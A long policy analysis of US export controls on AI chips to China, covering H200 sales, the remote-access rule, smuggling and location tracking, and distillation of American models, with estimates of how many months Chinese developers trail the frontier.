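In January 2026, the US government set its terms for AI chip sales to China. Officials review each export application individually, exports to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia sells to US customers, and sellers must check that buyers have no military purpose. The government also collects a 25% tariff on H200 chips that pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

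Beijing then refused to let Chinese companies buy the H200. By mid-May none had been sold to them, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), which suggests several motives. Chinese officials want a domestic chip industry and will accept somewhat worse AI models for now to get one. They also distrust American supply, because Washington allowed the H20, banned it in April 2025 after Chinese companies had built on it, and allowed it again in July. They may believe Chinese chips are already good enough, and they seem to care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model.

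In July Beijing relented a little, telling leading developers that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. A US official told Congress that month that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

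By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two unnamed sources said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25, but had since stopped shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

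The reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which works out at $4,000 per chip. In late October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (roughly $920,000) in China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $38,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy some 63,000 chips, which fits much better with several companies having 10,000 each. Either Nvidia has not counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources said.

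### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power is holding them back. DeepSeek has repeatedly called it its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. The tripling of server prices is better evidence, since buyers have no reason to overpay just to exaggerate their needs.

Money, rather than chips, could be the main constraint on Chinese AI developers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest is more about economics than ability, because developers need revenue to fund further investment. US cloud companies do spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. But McGuire attributes the difference mainly to the Chinese companies' lack of chips, and recent orders support him. ByteDance, Alibaba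 and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules permit, worth over $35 billion at list price. At least the largest Chinese companies will spend heavily when they can buy chips.

Even a real shortage of chips need not leave Chinese labs far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while GPT-5 scored 150.0. If training efficiency triples each year, six months of progress explains a factor of about 1.7 in compute. The remaining factor of nearly seven would come from some mix of Moonshot's own ingenuity, distillation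 from stronger models, training aimed at the benchmarks, and error in the GPT-5 estimate.

Matching existing AI models seems to take much less computing power than building the leading ones. So the shortage of computing power probably does more to keep Chinese developers from overtaking the leaders than to keep them from catching up to last year's models.

### Testing the three-million estimate

McGuire's best-known estimate is that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would add more AI computing power there that year than China's own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

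The estimate starts from the limits on Chinese manufacturing. US rules stop Chinese designers from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses a process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about 80% of the H200's rated processing power, and DeepSeek researchers found that in practice it performed only 60% as well as the H100, a close relative of the H200. According to Huawei's published plans, its 2026 chips will be less powerful than the 910C, and it will have nothing better than an H200 until the end of 2027.

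Huawei doesn't produce enough chips to make up for this. Estimates of its 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. McGuire deliberately uses a generous scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still finds that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The arithmetic is correct. If every Huawei chip counts as 0.8 of an H200, which overstates the performance of the newer ones, Huawei's output in the generous scenario equals 1.6 million H200s in 2026 and 3.2 million in 2027. Imports of 3 million H200s would bring the 2026 total to 4.6 million. Huawei's annual output would pass that total in 2028 if it doubled again, or in 2029 if the newer chips were as weak as planned.

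The inputs are less certain. McGuire's count dates from December 2025 and leaves out other Chinese makers such as Cambricon, which might add 12% to Huawei's total. He also cites an estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but had enough high-bandwidth memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. If memory limits production, Chinese progress in making high-bandwidth memory could raise output faster than the scenario assumes.

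The assumption that Nvidia would sell 3 million H200s to China has failed. Under Washington's later cap, if it applies to the H200 alone, Nvidia would first have to sell 6 million H200s to US customers, and it made only about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. Ten Chinese buyers with 100,000 chips each would have 1 million in total, but Beijing's reported ceiling is 200,000.

A simple model gives a sense of what each quantity would do. The leaders' training compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so their effective compute grows about twelvefold. If extra chips multiply a follower's compute by *k*, they move it forward by

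months gained = 12 × log *k* ÷ log 12

The table uses Huawei's 2026 output as the starting supply. The lower figure in each range comes from McGuire's generous scenario, and the higher one from his middle scenario, which assumes half as much output.

| H200s reaching China in 2026 | Addition to Huawei's output | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 (what $2.4 billion might buy) | 4–8% | 0.2–0.4 |
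| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling) | 13–25% | 0.6–1.1 |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 38–75% | 1.5–2.7 |
| 3,000,000 (McGuire's assumption) | 188–375% | 5.1–7.5 |

Chinese developers also have older chips and rent others abroad, which would make the true gains smaller than the model estimates, while the weakness of Huawei's newer chips would make them larger. The model also assumes that only compute is holding these developers back, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for these errors to matter much. The policy McGuire described could have closed most of the American lead, and the sales so far have closed perhaps a week or two of it.

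### Whether refusing to sell speeds up Chinese chipmaking

One argument for selling AI chips to China is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by September 2023 Huawei had a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and give companies less reason to adapt their software to them.

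But this works only if Chinese companies are free to buy the chips. Beijing can read the same argument, and it has rationed the H200 and pressed companies to use Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. McGuire had said Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get a better chip. Washington then offered a much better one, but Beijing waited another seven months and admitted only small quantities. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but protecting Chinese chipmakers now looks like the simpler explanation.

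Refusing to sell AI chips to China also can't raise Chinese production much in the short run. If SMIC and Huawei already sell everything they can make, extra demand raises their prices and profits but doesn't give them better equipment. Washington could allow sales of finished chips and still keep its separate ban on equipment.

Controls have probably had more effect on software. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and the Chinese developer Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on domestic ones, according to Brookings. Companies that have done this work are less likely to return to Nvidia whatever Washington decides. The fear that controls would speed up China's switch to domestic chips was a good reason for caution in 2022, but it is a weaker reason to loosen controls now, because Beijing would keep pushing for the switch either way.

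### The release of Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, a week after reports that Beijing would allow in some H200 chips, Moonshot AI released a model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-weight model yet, and Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by July 27. K3 needs less computation than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or experts, for each token.

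Moonshot also reported that changes to the design, data and training had improved K3's overall scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, meaning K2 would have needed roughly 2.5 times as much compute to match it. K2 had come out a year earlier, and efficiency across the field improves about threefold a year, so Moonshot was only keeping pace with other developers' methods. Such gains also multiply whatever computing power a developer has, so they don't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips or make additional chips less useful.

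Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported early results in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison, and ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. However, Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

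Harder tests supported Moonshot's modest claims about K3. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and no Chinese model in the comparison did better.

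### How far behind the followers are

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Published figures for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, largely because people measure the lag in different ways.

The newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model that matches it become public. On the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. A trailing developer's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so an estimate made at launch will be lower than one made a month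 later.

The choice of tests matters even more. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed K3 between the nearest leading models above and below it and got a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More than half of the first index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is very good. The Epoch index gives each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and then finds the ability *c* for each model that best fits the equation

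expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*c* − *d*)))

to all its results at once. Hard benchmarks therefore count properly, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Developers can also prepare their models for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In April 2026 the American institute, CAISI (2026), likewise put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its combined measure.

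Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long those tasks take a human. It found that open models were about 4.4 months behind the leading closed models, which can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

| Measurement | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
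| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Best open models since January | 4, on average |
| Mozilla, task length | Open models | 4.4 |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI, combined measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Open models | 8–10 |

All of these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, and the follower can take longer than that to reach today's frontier. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year, so it would need about seven months to gain those 8 points. Comparisons of public models also leave out models the leaders haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview, a model more capable than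 anything then on sale, six weeks before its limited release in April.

On ordinary public measures, the best Chinese models are three to five months behind, and on tests they can't prepare for, the lag may be twice that. There are some signs that the lag has shrunk. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But the longer record has no steady trend. SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's launch, while by Raschka's measure Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July of that year.

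### What the gap says about the controls

K3's scores don't show whether the controls worked, because we don't know how large the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought any chip they wanted. K3 came close to the frontier after almost four years of controls, which could mean that they failed. It was still months behind, though, and that lag could be the result of the controls.

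Amazon is a rough comparison for Chinese developers because export rules don't limit its access to chips. By Raschka's measure, its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when its weights were released on December 1, nearly three times as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been a month earlier. Amazon may not have put its best work into an open model, but a company can have plenty of chips and still trail Moonshot, so some of China's lag would probably exist without export controls.

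K3 is also only weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware, because Moonshot ran some of its published tests on Nvidia's H20 and tested K3's ability to write efficient code for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close to American models partly because US companies were holding back stronger ones over uncertainty about the law. Still, the episode shows that chip controls alone are not enough to keep Chinese models a full generation behind.

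### Superintelligence or a plateau

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser when the Biden administration imposed the controls. In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, he and Tal Feldman argued that the right policy depends on whether AI progress accelerates toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental work, or plateaus for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they argued, rivals would find it hard to imitate quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

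Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) framed the question the same way but reached the opposite answer. It argued that progress from scaling seemed to have stalled, with modest gains on selected benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. It also argued that if leading models were becoming commodities, blocking chip sales to China would only shut American companies out of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to their Chinese competitors.

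The best models were still improving. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 154.2 in December, or about 12 points a year. It reached 159.4 by April 2026, or about 14 points a year, and the Brookings commentary came out during that rise. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released three weeks before the commentary, could complete tasks that take a person about twelve hours. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every five and a half months. The best models also kept improving on their recent predecessors. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index in December, while a score of 337 was enough to match the best models in September.

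But fast progress doesn't prove Sullivan and Feldman's other possibility. Models could keep improving quickly for years while Chinese developers stay a few months behind, without the leader's advantage ever becoming permanent. In the measurements above, followers have so far trailed the best public American models by less than a year, which counts against the idea that advanced AI is hard to imitate. The measurements are less informative about a future in which AI does most AI research, since even a short lead might then grow.

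Without the plateau, there is still a commercial argument for selling. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. The same share of its recent data centre revenue would be at least $21 billion a quarter, almost nine times what it sold there. But the company can't earn most of that money for now, because Beijing doesn't want Chinese companies to spend it on Nvidia's chips.

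The June Brookings commentary makes a better argument, which is that a lag of a few months hardly matters to most users. A company that wants software to process invoices cares about price and reliability, and a model that could do the job in March can still do it in July. China's cheap electricity and low prices may matter more to such customers than benchmark scores. A lag matters much more in contests. A defender who can find a flaw months before an attacker's model can exploit it has time to repair it, and K3's failure in all 41 Chrome cases gives defenders that kind of advantage. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run, which measures of lag don't include.

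### The value of a month's lead

Selling chips to China is worthwhile only for someone who values a month of American lead at less than the revenue gained per month lost. In the model above, selling 3 million H200s at $38,000 each would bring in $114 billion and shorten the lead by 5.1 to 7.5 months, or $15–22 billion per month lost. For the 63,000 chips that Nvidia may have sold, the revenue is $7–13 billion per month lost. The true break-even point is lower than these figures, because chips cost money to make and because Nvidia, which by McGuire's account can barely meet US demand, could sell much of the same capacity elsewhere.

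The debate over how far AI will advance bears directly on whether to sell chips to China. Someone who expects a plateau might value a month's lead in a commodity product at almost nothing, and should sell. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence wins a lasting advantage worth $10 trillion should refuse if a month's lead raises the chance of winning by even half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion. These valuations fall well on either side of the break-even point. People who expect steady progress without a decisive moment are closer to break-even, and have to estimate what a month's lead is worth for narrower purposes such as cyber defence.

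Whether to sell AI chips to China depends more directly on how fast AI will advance and whether an early lead lasts than on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people who both put that probability at 20% can disagree about selling the chips if one thinks an American lead would make a catastrophe less likely and the other thinks it would only intensify the race.

Even the debate about superintelligence matters here only in proportion to the number of chips that reach China. As long as Beijing lets in only a few tens of thousands, Washington's decision on sales changes the gap between American and Chinese AI by days. The decision would matter far more if Beijing released a stockpile as large as the one reported in Hong Kong. Washington can withdraw a licence before the chips ship, but it can't take back chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

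## Closing the other routes to foreign catch-up

Chinese developers who can't import an advanced American chip can rent one in a data centre abroad or buy one from a smuggler. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, which reduces the number of chips they need. The United States is trying to close all three routes. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to stop Chinese developers from collecting their models' answers, and lawmakers have also proposed action.

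What each measure achieves depends on how much capability arrives by that route, and on whether Chinese developers can switch to another.

### Renting chips abroad

Export rules mostly depend on who owns the chip. In May, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed in guidance that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary already needed a licence to receive advanced chips (BIS, 2026). But a Malaysian company could import the same chips and rent them to that Chinese company over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such cloud access a path of least resistance around the controls on physical chips.

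The November rule applies when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and so scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A cluster of that size, using 16-bit numbers and running at 40% of its rated speed, would take about seven months to train Kimi K2.5. Computing power below the threshold is therefore enough for ordinary business use but not for training a flagship model.

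The threshold leaves more room for research because it applies to each data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A developer could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, which would be useless for one large training run but would suit many small experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

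The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before the rule must get a licence by February 17, 2027 or risk losing access to future American chips. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Some of this may not survive a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals are contestable, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in the bureau's authority over cloud services. The House passed a bill in January to close that gap.

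The rule's effect depends on how much of their training compute Chinese developers rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If renting accounts for a quarter to three-quarters of that, it supplies roughly 12–36% of the total. It probably supplies a larger share of training compute, because Beijing has pressed companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

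The model used above for chip sales can turn a lost share *s* into time:

months lost = −12 × log(1 − *s*) ÷ log 12

Losing 12% of its computing power would set a developer back about 0.6 months, and losing 36% about 2.2 months. If Grunewald is right, losing every smuggled and rented chip would delay Chinese developers by a little over three months.

The rule is probably much cheaper than refusing to sell chips to China, because a data centre can rent the same chips to someone else. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip was 7% lower in late November than at the end of October, according to one index. Even if the rule caused the whole fall, the data centres' other customers gain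 most of what the data centres lose.

### Moonshot's expected delay

The Business Times article also contains the most specific claim about what the rule will do. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, which matches the six-month figure. If a release takes a fixed amount of computation, losing a share *s* of the supply multiplies the time by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so the forecast of a doubling implies that Moonshot rents about half its computing power abroad. If only four of the six months depend on computation, the share rises to 60%. Either figure is plausible for a start-up that, unlike Alibaba, has no cloud business.

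A longer gap between releases would also raise Moonshot's average capability lag. A model that launches two months behind is eight months behind if its successor arrives after six months, and fourteen if it arrives after a year. The average lag would rise from five months to eight. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the difference, but a developer with less computing power would probably launch further behind.

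Unnamed insiders can be right about what a company expects and still be wrong about what will happen. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows licences and rentals below the threshold. It also can't fully account for adaptations Moonshot hasn't tried yet. We don't know the sources' motives either. A company hoping for a licence, or for Beijing's permission to import more H200s, benefits from describing a long delay, and so does an American official defending the rule. The report is therefore weak evidence for a delay of any particular length, though it is decent evidence that Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips.

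Moonshot's next major release won't settle the matter quickly. On the old schedule it would come in January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres, so we would learn almost nothing about the rule from an on-time release. A release after July would fit the forecast, but Moonshot lost access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at around the same time, which could also explain a delay.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

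Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to Grunewald, Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of this.

The dispute is now about how much is smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two leading AI supercomputers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records, since one country's exports should roughly match the other's imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia over those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap of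 about $3 billion, though differences in how customs officers classify goods could explain part of it. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), measures the chips by the power they use and puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

| Estimate | What it covers | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Servers through Malaysia, 2024–25 | 80,000, at $38,000 each |
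| Cited by Tavenner | All routes, 2024–25 | Over 450,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | 750,000–1,100,000, at 1.4–2 kilowatts each |

These figures are more compatible than they look, because Malaysia is only one route and the estimate in gigawatts isn't limited to two years. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace other routes, including purchases by universities. The total for 2024 and 2025 was probably in the hundreds of thousands. By comparison, Nvidia's legal sales to China in its latest quarter were perhaps 63,000.

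The Chip Security Act would deal with chips that go missing after export. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose inspections, company declarations or location signals.

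The strictest version uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up without copying the secret key. If the chip is disconnected, its new location can't be determined, but the lack of a reply is a reason to inspect.

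In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, and it means some tracking will happen without the act.

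Inspections are weaker. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which needn't be a surprise. An owner with a few weeks' notice could fill the racks with other servers. Whether the act does much will therefore depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department picks.

The number of smuggled chips may matter less to the decision on chip tracking than the debate suggests. Suppose tracking costs $100 per chip, an invented figure. Tracking all of the roughly 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia made in 2025 would then cost $450 million a year. If 225,000 chips a year reach China illegally and tracking halves that, the model used for H200 sales estimates that the American lead would grow by 0.3 to 0.6 months. Tracking is then worthwhile for anyone who values a month of lead at more than about $0.8–1.5 billion.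 If only 40,000 chips a year are smuggled, the break-even point rises to $4–8 billion, still well below the $15–22 billion at which selling 3 million H200s breaks even. So someone can consistently support both selling the H200s and tracking chips. However, the calculation assumes that smugglers' customers can't rent chips instead.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation is a way for one developer to benefit from the chips another developer has already used. It usually goes like this:

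1. The follower writes or collects many prompts, covering the skills it wants its model to learn.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If the teacher's owner forbids this, the follower may spread the requests over many accounts.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running programs to see whether they work.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.

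In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. The student learns most when the answers include the teacher's working, because it can then imitate the method as well as the result. Strictly speaking, distillation means training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a closed model mostly see only the text.

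Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek showed how much capability transfers by distilling R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Standard mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
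|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on standard mathematics but less than half of its score on the harder mathematics and the science questions. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and may do well on familiar benchmarks without being as good in general. Skill at acting in many different environments is even harder to transfer, because a model typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still has to build training environments and pay for the computation.

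Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, for a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Its evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. If "several-fold" means two to five times, the same model of catch-up implies that distillation saves a follower 3.3 to 7.8 months. That range is about as large as the whole lag of the best Chinese models, so the upper end is hard to believe unless those models would otherwise be about a year behind. *America First* argues that Kimi K3 definitely borrows something from American models, but that Chinese laboratories are very talented and have pioneered techniques that American ones now use.

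Even the lower end is as large as the loss from closing off all smuggled and rented chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore think distillation deserves particular attention among the ways American technology helps Chinese developers, because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable. American companies can close accounts that send suspicious requests, show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or reserve their best models for selected customers. These steps inconvenience honest customers, and none recovers answers that a follower has already saved.

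There are some signs that the safeguards work. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a single unnamed source told The Business Times. But Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If the best model it can still distill is a month behind the best one overall, Moonshot loses about a month at most. The safeguards of the least careful leading company therefore matter more than those of the most careful. The government could help, for example by setting a common standard or helping companies share information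 about suspicious accounts. Such measures can't stop anyone from distilling an American open-weight model, since its users don't need an account.

### Why the last open route matters most

Suppose a Chinese developer needs 100 units of computing power to release a major model every six months. It gets 40 units from chips it holds legally at home and 60 by renting abroad. It could also buy smuggled chips, which cost a little more. If it has less computing power, releases take proportionally longer.

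| Outside sources still open | Computing power | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Renting and smuggling | 100 | 6 |
| Smuggling, if it can supply all 60 units | 100 | 6 |
| Smuggling, if it can supply only 30 | 70 | 8.6 |
| Neither | 40 | 15 |

When smugglers can supply everything, closing the rental route raises the developer's costs but gains no time. Closing the smuggling route afterwards adds nine months. The results would be the same in the opposite order, so the gain shouldn't be credited to the second measure alone. The effect of closing a route depends on how much the remaining routes can expand.

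Smugglers probably can't replace all the rented chips, because large clusters are hard to move and hide, so the real case is nearer the third row. Closing only the rental route then adds 2.6 months, and closing both routes adds nine. Closing only the smuggling route adds nothing, because the developer can still rent all it needs. The November rule therefore makes chip tracking more valuable than it was in October. Some overseas data centres are also about to lose their Chinese customers and will have spare advanced chips, which an unscrupulous owner could ship to China. Location checks would catch that, but they can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that is where it should be.

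If the rule hurts Chinese developers badly, Beijing can also let in more of the H200s it has been keeping out, as long as Washington still allows the sales. An American policy that closed the rental route but still allowed those sales would partly defeat its own purpose.

Distillation could make up for the loss of some chips but not all of them, because training the student model still requires chips. A developer that loses half its chips could offset the loss if distillation made the rest twice as productive. A developer that already distils as much as it can, as Moonshot may, could not offset the loss this way.

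### Chatham House's case against relying on hardware

In April 2026, before the remote-access rule, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued that controls on chips and other hardware will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Developers also increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design, as DeepSeek did when it built a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. And countries gain from spreading AI through their economies, which they can do with smaller models that don't need the best chips. Chatham House therefore wants several layers of control, including compute thresholds, limits on who can query powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers, because evading all of them would be much harder than evading one.

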